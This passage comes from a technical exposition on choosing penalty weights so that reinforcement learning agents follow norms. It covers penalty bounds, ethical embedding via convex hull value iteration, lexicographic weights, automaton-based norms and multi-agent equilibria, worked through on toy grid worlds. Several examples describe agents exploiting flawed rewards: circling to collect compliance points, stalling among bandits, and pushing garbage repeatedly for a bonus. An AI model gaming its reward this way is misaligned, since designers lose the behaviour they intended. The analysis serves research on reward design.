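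If the task rewards continue after a violation, the agent no longer fears losing them, and the penalty has to make up the difference. For a single charge that arrives H steps after the act, the argument used for the immediate violation gives a bound of (r_max − r_min)/((1 − γ)γ^H). With rewards from −1 to 20 and γ at 0.99, the bounds compare as follows:

| Steps from act to charge | Cost per step, task rewards stop | Equivalent single charge, task rewards stop | Single charge, task rewards continue |
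|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 322 | 2,322 |
| 100 | 37.4 | 3,737 | 5,737 |
| 500 | 3,176 | 317,600 | 319,600 |

The last two columns always differ by 2,000, the most that task rewards after the failure could be worth. For short delays this difference is nearly the whole bound, so a designer who applies a figure from a model with absorbing failure to an ordinary norm may set the penalty far too low. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to failures that do not end the run if the designer raises the threshold to allow for later rewards.

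Repetition can raise the smallest penalty that works, as well as the bound. Suppose the delivery agent starts a new delivery as soon as it finishes one. If it always takes the road, its deliveries are worth 8.75 in total. If it goes through the yard once and then keeps to the road, it earns 18 − p for the first delivery and 0.81 × 8.75 = 7.08 for the rest. A penalty of 11.72 was enough for a single delivery. It now has to exceed 16.34 because the shortcut also brings every later delivery forward by ten moves.

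The penalty has to be higher still if the agent keeps benefiting from a single violation. If the agent could forge a permit once, incur the penalty p for the forgery and use the yard freely from then on, its deliveries would be worth 18 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 94.7. Only a penalty above 86 would deter the forgery. The coarse bound of 200 covers all these cases, even if the designer hasn't thought of them.

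A designer can also turn a repeatable violation into an absorbing failure. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues do this in *The Weakest Link* (2026), where they train a small language model to reason like a larger one. After each word or word fragment, they calculate how unlikely the text so far is, on average, under the larger model. Once that average passes a threshold, the small model receives a fixed negative reward for the rest of the text. They argue that under an ordinary sum of penalties, a model can make up for one badly flawed step by adding plenty of safe, predictable text. Their proof of compliance covers only the limit as the penalty grows to infinity, so it doesn't give a designer a specific penalty to use.

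### Tighter bounds

Later work has narrowed some of the quantities used to calculate the penalty. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which deals with agents that learn from a fixed dataset, takes the highest and lowest rewards from the H steps before failure instead of from the whole environment. This makes sense for the highest reward, since an agent heading for failure can collect only the rewards in those steps. It is harder to justify for the lowest reward, because the safe alternative may pass through other, less rewarding states. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) reduce the task reward in states where failure seems likely, which lets them use a lower maximum for what an unsafe act can earn. They keep Thomas and colleagues' condition for C unchanged.

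In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have the agent set the penalty itself instead of using a fixed bound. The agent tracks its highest and lowest estimates of the value of any state and uses the difference as the penalty. Because this difference reflects the rewards the agent has found it can earn, it can be much smaller than a penalty based on the extreme rewards, but it is only as reliable as the estimates.

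No bound of this type applies if the penalty shrinks to nothing for small violations. Suppose a driver gains one point for each kilometre per hour above the speed limit and loses c times the square of the excess. The driver's total is highest at 1/(2c) above the limit, so speeding pays off however large c is. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties typically match a constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity (and large coefficients can make learning less stable). *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) likewise notes that a penalty based on the distance from a permitted region still allows excursions at any finite strength. A fixed penalty for any excess avoids this problem.

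*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a class of well-behaved problems called convex programs, a penalty proportional to the amount by which violations exceed a limit gives the same solutions as a strict limit if the penalty rate is above the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable task return rises as the limit loosens. If the delivery agent may use the yard in a small share of its runs, its average return rises by 11.72 for each extra violation per run, so its multiplier is 11.72, the same as the smallest working penalty from the original map. However, to find the multiplier, the designer has to know the best compliant policy's return and how much a violation would add to it, and the coarse bounds were meant to avoid the need for this information.

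## Ethical embedding: computing the weight for one environment

A designer who has the full table of states, actions, transitions and rewards doesn't need the coarse bounds and can calculate the smallest weight that works by comparing the policies available in that one environment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that such a weight exists under one condition and gave an algorithm for finding it. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) describes the approach as designing the environment instead of the agent. The designer changes only the reward, so that any optimal policy a standard learner finds is also ethical.

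### Ethical and ethical-optimal policies

The method starts from a task reward R₀, a normative reward R_N that is negative for violations, and an evaluative reward R_E that is positive for praiseworthy acts. Every policy therefore has three values, V₀, V_N and V_E, one for each reward.

A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher V_N or V_E. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher task value, V₀. The delivery agent has a norm to follow but no praiseworthy acts to perform, so every policy that stays out of the school yard is ethical, even one that never leaves the depot. Of these policies, only the one that follows the road straight to the door is ethical-optimal, because it has the highest task value.

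The embedding problem is to reproduce this ranking with a weighted sum. The designer looks for positive weights w_N and w_E such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward

R₀ + w_N R_N + w_E R_E

is ethical-optimal. It is not enough for one optimal policy to be ethical-optimal, because a learner may settle on any of the policies that tie for first place.

The problem has no solution unless at least one ethical policy exists, and there may be none, because the policy with the highest V_N may not have the highest V_E. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge without knocking anyone into the river and must rescue anyone who has fallen in. If the robot could reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, it could achieve the best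 V_N or the best V_E but not both, so no policy would be ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that an ethical policy exists, and compare this assumption to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can".

### Why a large enough weight exists

Under that condition, the existence theorem guarantees that some weight w > 0, applied to both ethical rewards, makes every policy that is optimal for R₀ + w(R_N + R_E) ethical-optimal. The conference paper only sketches the proof. The full proof is in a workshop paper from the same year, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021).

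The proof covers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, but its result also holds for policies that pick actions at random. A random policy can be optimal only if every action it might pick is optimal, so if an unethical random policy were optimal, some unethical deterministic policy would be optimal too.

Let E be the ethical value V_N + V_E, and let E* be its maximum, which every ethical policy reaches. Suppose an unethical policy ρ is optimal under some weight. An ethical policy maximizes both V_N and V_E, so ρ must fall short on at least one of them in some state, where E_ρ is therefore lower than E*. In that state, each unit added to the weight raises the ethical policy's total value relative to ρ's by E* − E_ρ. A large enough increase therefore overcomes any lead ρ had from its task reward, and once ρ stops being optimal, it is not optimal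 at any higher weight.

Some unethical policies need a larger increase in the weight to eliminate than others. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of the unethical policies needs the largest increase, and a weight that eliminates it eliminates all the others. An optimal policy always exists, so every optimal policy at this weight must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, E*, so the weighted sum ranks them by task value alone, and the optimal ones are therefore ethical-optimal.

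Dargasz argues that giving numerical values to the outcomes of actions fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. The theorem partly answers this, because it reproduces a ranking in which no amount of task reward makes up for a violation, and a consequentialist need not share that ranking. But the agent itself still adds up rewards and penalties.

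### The threshold as a ratio

The proof also shows how to calculate the weight. The ethical-optimal policy beats ρ when V₀* + wE* is greater than V₀^ρ + wE_ρ, and rearranging gives

w > (V₀^ρ − V₀*) / (E* − E_ρ)

The numerator is the extra task value that ρ earns, and the denominator is its shortfall in ethical value. The weight must exceed this ratio for every unethical policy, so the threshold weight is the largest ratio. For the delivery agent, whose yard route has a shortfall of one violation, the ratio is again 11.72.

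The policy that violates the norm most does not always have the largest ratio, so a smaller violation can set the threshold for the weight. Suppose the delivery agent has a third route, a lane beside the school fence that takes ten moves instead of the road's twelve. On one trip in ten, the agent's wheels cross into the yard on the first move. The lane is worth 20 × 0.9⁹ = 7.75 for the task and −0.1 for the norm. It gains 1.47 over the road, and dividing by the shortfall of 0.1 gives a ratio of 14.7. A weight of 12 stops the agent from driving through the yard, but the agent still takes the lane and commits an average of 0.1 violations per trip.

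This is also why the number of policies has to be finite. For the speeding driver whose penalty grows with the square of the excess, the ratio at x kilometres per hour over the limit is x/x², or 1/x. If the car's speed changes in steps of 1 km/h, any weight above 1 is enough, but with steps of 0.01 km/h the weight must exceed 100. If the driver can choose any speed, the ratios have no maximum. The theorem doesn't apply there, because it covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

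The comparison also depends on where the agent starts. A second depot is also one move from the yard but twenty moves from the door by road. From there, the road is worth only 2.70, and the ratio for the yard rises to 15.3. If a designer calculates the weight for the first depot and then uses it for both, the van from the second depot will enter the yard.

In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore require the ethical-optimal policy to score strictly higher than its rivals in every state. No weight could satisfy this literally, because in some states the agent has nothing left to decide and all sensible policies tie. The requirement makes sense for states where the policies' ethical values differ. The workshop version checks only states where a run can begin, which covers everything the agent does if it follows its optimal policy from there.

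### Finding the policies that matter

An environment with 20 states and six actions in each has 6²⁰ deterministic policies, more than three quadrillion, so a designer cannot calculate the ratio for each one. Most can be ignored because they are not optimal for any weight. The policies that are optimal for at least one weight form the convex hull.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, explain the idea with a guinea pig in a maze. On each run it can reach one of four stashes of food, which hold (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) units of hay and carrot. The first stash is best if hay has more than 0.6 of the total weight in the animal's tastes, the second is best if carrot has more than 0.6, and the third is best in between. The fourth stash is off the hull because no choice of weights makes it the best, even though no other stash has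 at least as much of both foods.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) concludes that, in general, a designer who tries successive sets of fixed weights can recover only points on the hull. This does not obstruct ethical embedding, because the existence theorem implies that the ethical-optimal policies are always on the hull.

To find the hull, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each pair of state and action, and repeatedly replaces it with the immediate reward plus γ times the best number available in the next state. The convex hull version keeps a set of reward vectors for each pair instead. To update a set, the algorithm

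1. pools the vectors of all actions available in the next state,
2. discards any that no weight would make the best,
3. multiplies the rest by γ and adds the immediate reward vector.

If an action has several possible outcomes, the algorithm combines their sets of vectors in proportion to the outcomes' probabilities and again discards the vectors that are optimal for no weight.

In the yard, the delivery agent's only useful move leads to the door and has the vector (20, 0). Entering the yard adds a violation, which gives (0, −1) + 0.9 × (20, 0) = (18, −1). The depot's set also contains (7.75, −0.1) for the lane and (6.28, 0) for the road. The algorithm keeps all three because each is best for some weights: the yard up to 11.4, the lane from 11.4 to 14.7, and the road above 14.7. If the lane saved one move instead of two, its vector would be (6.97, −0.1). The algorithm would discard it, because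 it would need a weight above 12.3 to beat the yard and below 7.0 to beat the road.

Barrett and Narayanan prove the method correct by fixing an arbitrary weight and tracking the best weighted score in each set. Choosing the best vector from each set separately gives the best total, so each update changes this score exactly as ordinary value iteration with that weight would. The algorithm in effect runs value iteration for all weights at once, and it converges as quickly for each weight as ordinary value iteration does.

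After computing the hull, the designer picks the policies with the highest V_N + V_E, which are the ethical-optimal ones, and then solves the inequalities that compare them with the rest, in which the weight is the only unknown. With n policies on the hull and |S| states, there are n × |S| inequalities. Each gives a lower limit on the weight, and the highest limit is the threshold.

The workshop version needs fewer comparisons. As the weight rises, the policies on the hull become optimal in order of their ethical value, so the last change is always from the policy with the second-highest ethical value to the one with the highest. A designer can ignore every other policy and calculate one ratio for each starting state. In the delivery example, the designer compares the road with the lane and leaves out the yard.

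Computing the hull takes almost all the time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give its running time as O(n log n) times that of ordinary value iteration. They reduce this by considering only weights of the form (1, w, w), which leaves two rewards instead of three: the task reward and the sum of the ethical rewards. The general algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of rewards, which becomes a problem again when there are several values to rank, as in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026).

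The size of n is hard to predict. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weight, and the hull is as large as the full list of policies. In practice it can be much smaller. Barrett and Narayanan tested a grid world in which an agent gathers two resources while enemies may attack it, and found that only six policies were optimal for some choice of positive weights. Even when the hull is small, the method needs the complete transition table and a pass through every state, which rules out exact calculation in large environments.

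### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a small grid world. Two agents, L and R, start side by side and walk to separate goals, and a piece of garbage lies directly in front of L. Only L learns. It can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in any of those directions. R walks forward every turn, except that half the time it pauses on its first turn.

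L earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other move. The normative reward is −10 for pushing the garbage onto R. The evaluative reward is 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three policies are on the hull:

| Policy | What L does | V₀ | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the garbage at R | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
| Regimented | Gets past the garbage without hitting R | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
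| Ethical | Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

With the workshop paper's discount factor of 0.7, the task values are those of routes with four, five and six moves. On the six-move route, the rewards for the first five moves total −2.77 after discounting and the goal adds 20 × 0.7⁵ = 3.36, so the task value is 0.59. The bin reward arrives on the fifth move and is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4. L throws the garbage on its first move, so the penalty for that is not discounted.

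The Unethical and Regimented policies score the same when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, which gives the first switch:

w = (4.67 − 2.27) / 10 = 0.24

The Regimented and Ethical policies score the same when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, which gives the second:

w = (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7

The ratio formula compares each policy with the Ethical one. The ratio is 0.7 for the Regimented policy and (4.67 − 0.59) / (2.4 + 10) = 0.33 for the Unethical policy. The threshold for the whole ethical objective is the larger ratio, 0.7, which comes from the Regimented policy even though that policy breaks no norm.

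The figure of 0.7 has a simple explanation. On the fifth move, L could be stepping onto its goal for 20 points. If it bins the garbage instead, it loses 1 point and reaches the goal a move later, which is worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The detour costs 7 points and the bin reward is 10, so the weight has to be above 7 ÷ 10. (That this equals the discount factor is a coincidence.)

The weighted scores show what L does at each weight:

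| Weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 2.27 | 1.07 | Unethical |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 | Regimented |
| 0.7 | −2.33 | 2.27 | 2.27 | Tie |
| 0.71 | −2.43 | 2.27 | 2.29 | Ethical |
| 1 | −5.33 | 2.27 | 2.99 | Ethical |

At a weight of 0.5, L never throws the garbage at R, but it doesn't take it to the bin either. A designer who checked only the record of violations would find nothing wrong. If the designer wanted only to enforce the prohibition, 0.5 is more than enough, since the threshold weight is 0.24, equivalent to a penalty of 2.4 points for hitting R. The coarse bound for the same rewards and discount factor would be 21 ÷ 0.3 = 70 points, almost thirty times as much. Requiring the praiseworthy act as well raises the weight to 0.7. With separate weights, the designer could leave w_N at about 0.24 and raise only w_E, but a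 single weight is simpler, and the heavier penalty does not change the optimal policy.

The workshop version reports different values for the same game. Its Unethical policy has a normative value of −5, which is consistent with a throw that hits R only half the time, depending on whether R pauses. Its Regimented policy has a task value of 1.43 and an evaluative value of 1.2, exactly what L would earn by taking the garbage to the bin in half its runs. The first switch moves to (4.67 − 1.43) / (1.2 + 5) = 0.52, so a weight of 0.5 would no longer secure even the prohibition. The second switch stays at 0.7 because the Regimented policy's extra task value over the Ethical policy and its shortfall in evaluative value are both half what they were before.

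The evaluative reward also has to stop after L first receives it. If L could collect 10 points for every further push while the garbage lay in the bin, the policy with the highest V_E would be to keep pushing forever, which would have an ethical value of 8 instead of 2.4. The embedding would then find a weight that makes this policy optimal, since the theorem takes the ethical rewards as given.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71. At exactly 0.7 the Regimented and Ethical policies tie, and a learner could settle on either, so the weight has to be higher. In theory any increase above 0.7 is enough, and they chose 0.01. L then loses 7.1 points for hitting R and gains 7.1 for using the bin. They trained L with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations, and it learned to take the garbage to the bin on the way to its goal. Its values settled at the Ethical policy's values of 0.59 and 2.4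 in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Rodríguez Soto's thesis reports a similar result for a conversational agent that has to collect as much information as possible in a survey while asking its questions respectfully.

The workshop paper looks for the smallest weight that works, so as to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. The drawback is a thin margin. At a weight of 0.71, the Ethical policy scores only 0.024 more than the Regimented one, about 1 per cent. Tabular Q-learning can detect a difference that small in a game of this size, but an agent whose value estimates were off by a few hundredths could easily learn the wrong policy. At a weight of 1, the optimal policy is the same and the margin is 0.72, thirty times as large.

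## Several norms and several agents

Basic ethical embedding applies one weight to the whole ethical objective, and it works only if a single policy is best for every part of that objective. With several norms, such a policy may not exist, as in Dargasz's example of the robot on the bridge.

Ranking the norms removes this problem. The first step keeps only the policies with the best value for the top-ranked norm. The next step keeps those among them with the best value for the second norm, and so on down the list, which ends with the task. At least one policy always remains. This order is called lexicographic and works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only when the first letters match.

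Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues prove in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023) that every finite environment has a set of positive weights, one per objective, under which all optimal policies respect the ranking. Their proof starts with the task and the lowest-ranked norm, whose weight is given by the threshold ratio. To add a higher norm, they merge the task and the lower norm into a single weighted reward, which leaves two objectives again, and apply the same ratio. Each norm's weight must therefore outweigh everything ranked below it, including the penalties for breaking lower norms.

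### The smallest weights

To find the weights, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the convex hull with convex hull value iteration. They sort its policies by the ranking and take the top one as the reference policy. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, then finds the weights that make the reference policy win. Every rival policy on the hull contributes one inequality:

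w · V(reference) ≥ w · V(rival) + ε

Here w · V is the sum of a policy's values, each multiplied by its weight, and ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. The task's weight stays at 1, and all other weights must be positive.

In an example from the paper, an agent makes a single choice between four actions. The table lists them in their correct order, with their scores under three sets of weights (for the top objective, the second objective and the task):

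| Action | Top objective | Second objective | Task | Weights 100, 10, 1 | Weights 4, 3, 1 | Weights 0.25, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 47 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 | 8.5 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 | 8.75 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the first two sets of weights. The third set also ranks A first, although it gives the top objective only a quarter of the weight it gives the task. But it ranks D, the worst action, second, so an agent that lost access to A would choose D. The linear program checks only that the reference policy wins, so its weights may rank the other policies wrongly.

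The paper's main example is a simulated car for which safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above reaching the destination. The car loses 10 points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 for driving over a bumpy area. One of the 14 policies on the hull avoids both and still reaches the destination, with a task value of 6 instead of the 10 it could earn by ignoring safety and comfort. The computed weights were 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, and a simple Q-learning agent trained with them learned the reference policy.

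With these weights, the car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. This does no harm in an environment where the car can always avoid both. If swerving onto a bumpy area were the only way to miss a pedestrian, the same penalties would favour hitting the pedestrian. The designer would have to include that situation in the environment before calculating the weights.

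The car example also shows a flaw in the linear program, which minimises the reference policy's weighted score. This policy never hits a pedestrian or a bump, so its score is 6 whatever the weights are, and minimising it does not favour small weights. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* fixes this by minimising the sum of the norms' weights instead.

The time needed to compute the hull rises steeply with the number of objectives. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it on grid worlds with one dimension per objective and seven cells along each dimension, so the number of states also grew, from 2,401 with four objectives to more than 800,000 with seven. Four objectives took about 6 seconds, five took 49 seconds, six took nearly 12 minutes and seven took almost five hours. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program never took more than a few hundredths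 of a second. A designer who changes the ranking has to repeat only these two steps, because the hull already contains the best policy for every possible ranking.

### Powers of a large base

The weights 100, 10 and 1 in the table are powers of 10. Sherali and Soyster showed in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that such weights reproduce a lexicographic order if the base is large enough. Outside reinforcement learning, Letsios and Misener describe this weighting in *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) as a standard way to rank objectives when assigning jobs to machines, where the latest finishing time matters most, then the second latest, and so on.

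Give the task rank 0, the lowest norm rank 1, and so on upwards, and let each objective's weight be b raised to its rank. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two policies on a norm, and let D be the largest difference on any objective below the top one. Suppose two policies tie on every norm above rank k and differ at rank k. The better one gains at least δ × b^k there. On everything lower it can lose at most D × (b^(k−1) + … + b + 1), which is less than D × b^k/(b − 1). The gain is therefore larger whenever

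b ≥ 1 + D/δ

In the table, δ is 1 and D is 6, so any base of 7 or more is enough. Unlike the linear program, this method ranks all the policies correctly, including those that are not optimal.

The proof needs a smallest non-zero difference, which always exists if the number of options is finite. A linear program with a bounded set of options may have infinitely many, but a large enough base still picks out the right optimum because it only has to rank the corners of the set correctly. A finite environment meets the condition, but the example of the driver who can choose any speed does not.

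Finding the base requires a lower limit on δ but not the hull, and δ can be tiny when policies differ only in a small chance of a violation. If the smallest difference were 0.01 instead of 1, the base would rise from 7 to 601, and the highest-ranked of three norms would need a weight of about 217 million. Weights this large are correct in theory but of little use for training.

The weights can also depend on where the agent starts, as they did for the delivery agent's two depots. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, show how to calculate weights for a ranked linear program that remain valid whatever the right-hand sides of its constraints are. In a standard linear program for a Markov decision process, the right-hand sides are the probabilities of starting in each state, so a single set of weights would cover both depots. They guarantee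 that the number of digits in the weights grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the weights can still be very large.

### Norms as automata

A weight has no effect unless the system can tell when the agent has broken the norm. This is harder for norms about sequences of events, such as an obligation to reach the market by sundown after leaving home, because no single move shows whether the agent has complied. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), handle such norms by adapting the restraining bolt, a technique that rewards an agent for satisfying formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Their normative restraining bolt instead has a formula for each violation and a penalty for satisfying it.

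The violation formula for an obligation to do α whenever β holds is "eventually, β holds and α does not". Software translates each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state according to what happens at each step. The automaton for the sundown norm starts in an idle state and switches to a waiting state when the agent is at home. It returns to idle if the agent visits the market. If the sun sets while the automaton is in the waiting state, it moves to a final state and the agent receives the penalty.

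The agent's state includes the state of every automaton, so in the evening the agent can tell whether it has been to the market. The reward then depends only on the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires, and ordinary Q-learning works. The automata also require much less computation during training than the theorem prover in Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments, because their transitions fit in a table.

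The automaton has to be reset after a violation. Otherwise the formula "eventually, the agent enters a dangerous area" would stay true for the rest of the run after one entry, and a second entry would not change the penalty. For most norms, the automaton returns to its initial state. For an obligation to maintain a condition until a deadline, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the agent is penalized again for each further step in which the condition doesn't hold.

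A permission that makes an exception to a norm carries a bonus equal to the norm's penalty. In one test, the agent lost 100 points for cutting wood but also gained 100 if it was carrying none, so it received no net penalty for the first piece.

The delivery agent that earned points for compliance drove in circles to collect them. Neufeld and colleagues show with a small example that changing the size of such a reward may not help. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting a piece of wood or ore and 100 for each piece it unloads at the market. A norm forbids cutting wood. Suppose the merchant receives a reward of r for every step on which it doesn't break this norm. With γ at 0.9, r must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1, for the merchant to obey the norm. But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits, making escape attempts that always fail, until it has taken so much damage that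 the run ends. This takes five steps longer than going to market, and the merchant earns r on each extra step. For the merchant to prefer the market, r must be below about 60.0, so no value of r achieves both.

The penalty must still exceed 103.1 points to make the merchant leave the wood alone, but the merchant earns nothing by staying with the bandits, so a penalty of 104 is enough.

### The Travelling Merchant

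Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error in their 2024 paper. The ordered version in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* treats each norm as a separate objective, and the designer only has to rank the norms. It then computes the penalties using the hull and the modified linear program.

The unordered version can guarantee the fewest violations of every norm only if each state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once. The ordered version doesn't need this condition. Every policy that is optimal under the computed weights minimizes the discounted count of violations of the top norm, then that of the second norm among the policies that achieve this minimum, and so on. Because the counts are discounted, an agent may choose more violations later over fewer now. With γ at 0.9, for example, it would choose two violations seven moves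 from now over a single violation now, because the two together count as 0.96 of a violation now.

The case studies use a larger version of the merchant's world, in which the merchant crosses a map, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. When bandits attack in a dangerous area, it can fight, give up its goods by unloading them, or try in vain to escape. The paper reports these weights, which are also the penalties in points because each violation counts as −1:

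| Case | Norm | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting norms | Reach the market by sundown (ranked first) | 15.5 |
| Conflicting norms | Stay out of dangerous areas (ranked second) | 57.5 |
| Forced movement towards the market | Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Forced movement towards the market | Unload if attacked in a dangerous area | 67.7 |

In the first case, the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. When the merchant's only norm was the ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out. When it had both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area to reach the market by sundown but stayed out of a second one, even though the route through that area offered more resources.

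The norm that takes priority in the conflict has by far the lower weight. Part of the reason is that the merchant already earns money by going to market, so its task encourages it to follow the sundown norm and a smaller penalty for being late is enough. The ban on dangerous areas needs a larger penalty because the merchant makes more money on the dangerous route. The weights depend on the incentives each norm has to overcome in a given environment, so they don't show how important the norms are, and here they rank the norms in the opposite order to the designer's priorities.

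The ban's weight falls from 57.5 to 2.9 in the second case, although the norm is worded the same way. The environment now forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market, and a second norm requires it to unload its goods if bandits attack. The paper does not separate the effects of these two changes, but the second would explain a large drop. A merchant that has to surrender its goods to the bandits gains little by taking the dangerous route, so even a small penalty keeps it away.

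The norm about unloading is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the rule about walking pace in the school yard. A single formula cannot properly express both this norm and the ban on entering dangerous areas. A merchant can satisfy "never enter a dangerous area, and unload if attacked in one" only by staying out, so once it enters, it has violated the formula and has no further reason to unload. Giving each norm its own automaton and penalty solves this. The merchant unloaded in the first dangerous area, which it had to enter, and then avoided the second. Neufeld and colleagues had obtained the same behaviour with hand-chosen penalties of 5 and 120, each a little under twice the computed weight.

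In a third case, a ban on cutting wood received a weight of 88.1. After 15 time steps, a permission to cut wood when carrying none took effect, with a bonus of the same size. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and left the rest. The agent can handle such changes because it keeps a separate Q-function for each norm and can switch it on or off when choosing an action. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but does not have to recompute the hull. However, the stored Q-functions assume that the agent keeps following the policy it learned before the change, so switching a norm does not by itself guarantee an optimal policy for the new norms.

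The automata increase the time and memory needed to compute the hull, because the number of states is multiplied by the number of states in each automaton. For the conflict between sundown and danger, the calculation took about two and a half hours on one server core and used somewhat less than 256 gigabytes of memory. The other two cases ran on an ordinary machine with 16 gigabytes. A designer computes the hull only once, before training. However, the merchant's map is small, and larger environments need approximate methods such as restraining bolts with neural networks.

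### When other agents are learning too

All these calculations assume that the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed. If several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, and the best policy for one depends on what the rest do. The usual reference point is then a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium is dominant if each agent's policy is best for it whatever the others do.

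The goal of multi-agent ethical embedding is to find a weight that makes ethical conduct a dominant equilibrium. It applies to environments where each agent has a policy that is best for the ethical objective whatever the others do, and that is the best of such policies for the agent's own task. A large enough weight always exists in these environments, for the same reason as with one agent.

The calculation has two stages, each of which treats one agent at a time. The designer first fixes an arbitrary behaviour for all agents but one and finds that agent's best policy, with the ethical reward ranked above its task. Repeating this for every agent gives the reference equilibrium. The designer then fixes all agents but one at their reference policies and runs the single-agent embedding to find the weight that makes the remaining agent's reference policy its best response. The agents usually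 need different weights, and the designer uses the largest for all of them.

This procedure was tested on a game in which two agents gather apples on a small grid. Each needs 10 apples to survive, but when both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. An agent loses a point for each step it has fewer than 10 apples, gains a point for each apple it gathers and loses a point for each apple it donates. The ethical reward is −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough apples, and 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room.

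With a box that holds five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so both received 2.6. A weight of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, would make up for the donated apple itself. The rest presumably covers the move spent on donating, which the agent could have used to gather more. The weight was 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for one that holds fifteen.

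The agents learned independently by Q-learning and then played 50 games of 400 steps in each environment. Without the ethical rewards, the less efficient agent failed to survive in 60 per cent of the games. With the ethical rewards, both agents survived every game, whatever the size of the box. The more efficient agent gathered enough for itself and then donated. The other took apples from the box until it had enough, and later donated too. A larger box made the final shares more equal. The agents saw apple counts only in broad categories such as "not enough" and "surplus", which cut the number of states from over 5 million to 18,432. The weights are therefore exact only for this simplified game.

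The existence theorem shows that there is at least one dominant equilibrium in which every agent behaves ethically, but it does not rule out other equilibria. If each agent's ethical policy is strictly better for it than any alternative, whatever the other agents do, there are no others. If an alternative is equally good, other equilibria may exist, and agents that learn independently could settle on an unethical one.

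The calculated weight also depends on the assumption that an agent needs the strongest incentive when all the others are already behaving ethically. This is plausible when one helper is enough. If several people walk past a drowning child, for example, each has the most reason to leave the rescue to someone else when the others are sure to help. But in other situations, one agent's violation makes violations more tempting for the rest.

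Suppose two delivery vans serve neighbouring customers, and a customer who sees the neighbour served much earlier cancels the order. If both vans take the road, each earns 6.28. A van that cuts through the school yard earns 18 minus the penalty, so while the other van keeps to the road, any penalty above 11.72 makes the road more profitable. But if the other van uses the yard, a van on the road earns nothing because its customer cancels, so the yard is more profitable unless the penalty is at least 18. With a penalty of 12, there are therefore two equilibria, one with both vans on the road and one with both in the yard, where each earns 6. The two-step calculation would miss the second equilibrium because it gives only the 11.72 threshold, which applies when the other van stays on the road.

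## The assumptions behind the guarantee

Ethical embedding promises that a large enough weight will make an agent comply. That promise is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. One policy is at least as good as every other on all parts of the ethical objective.
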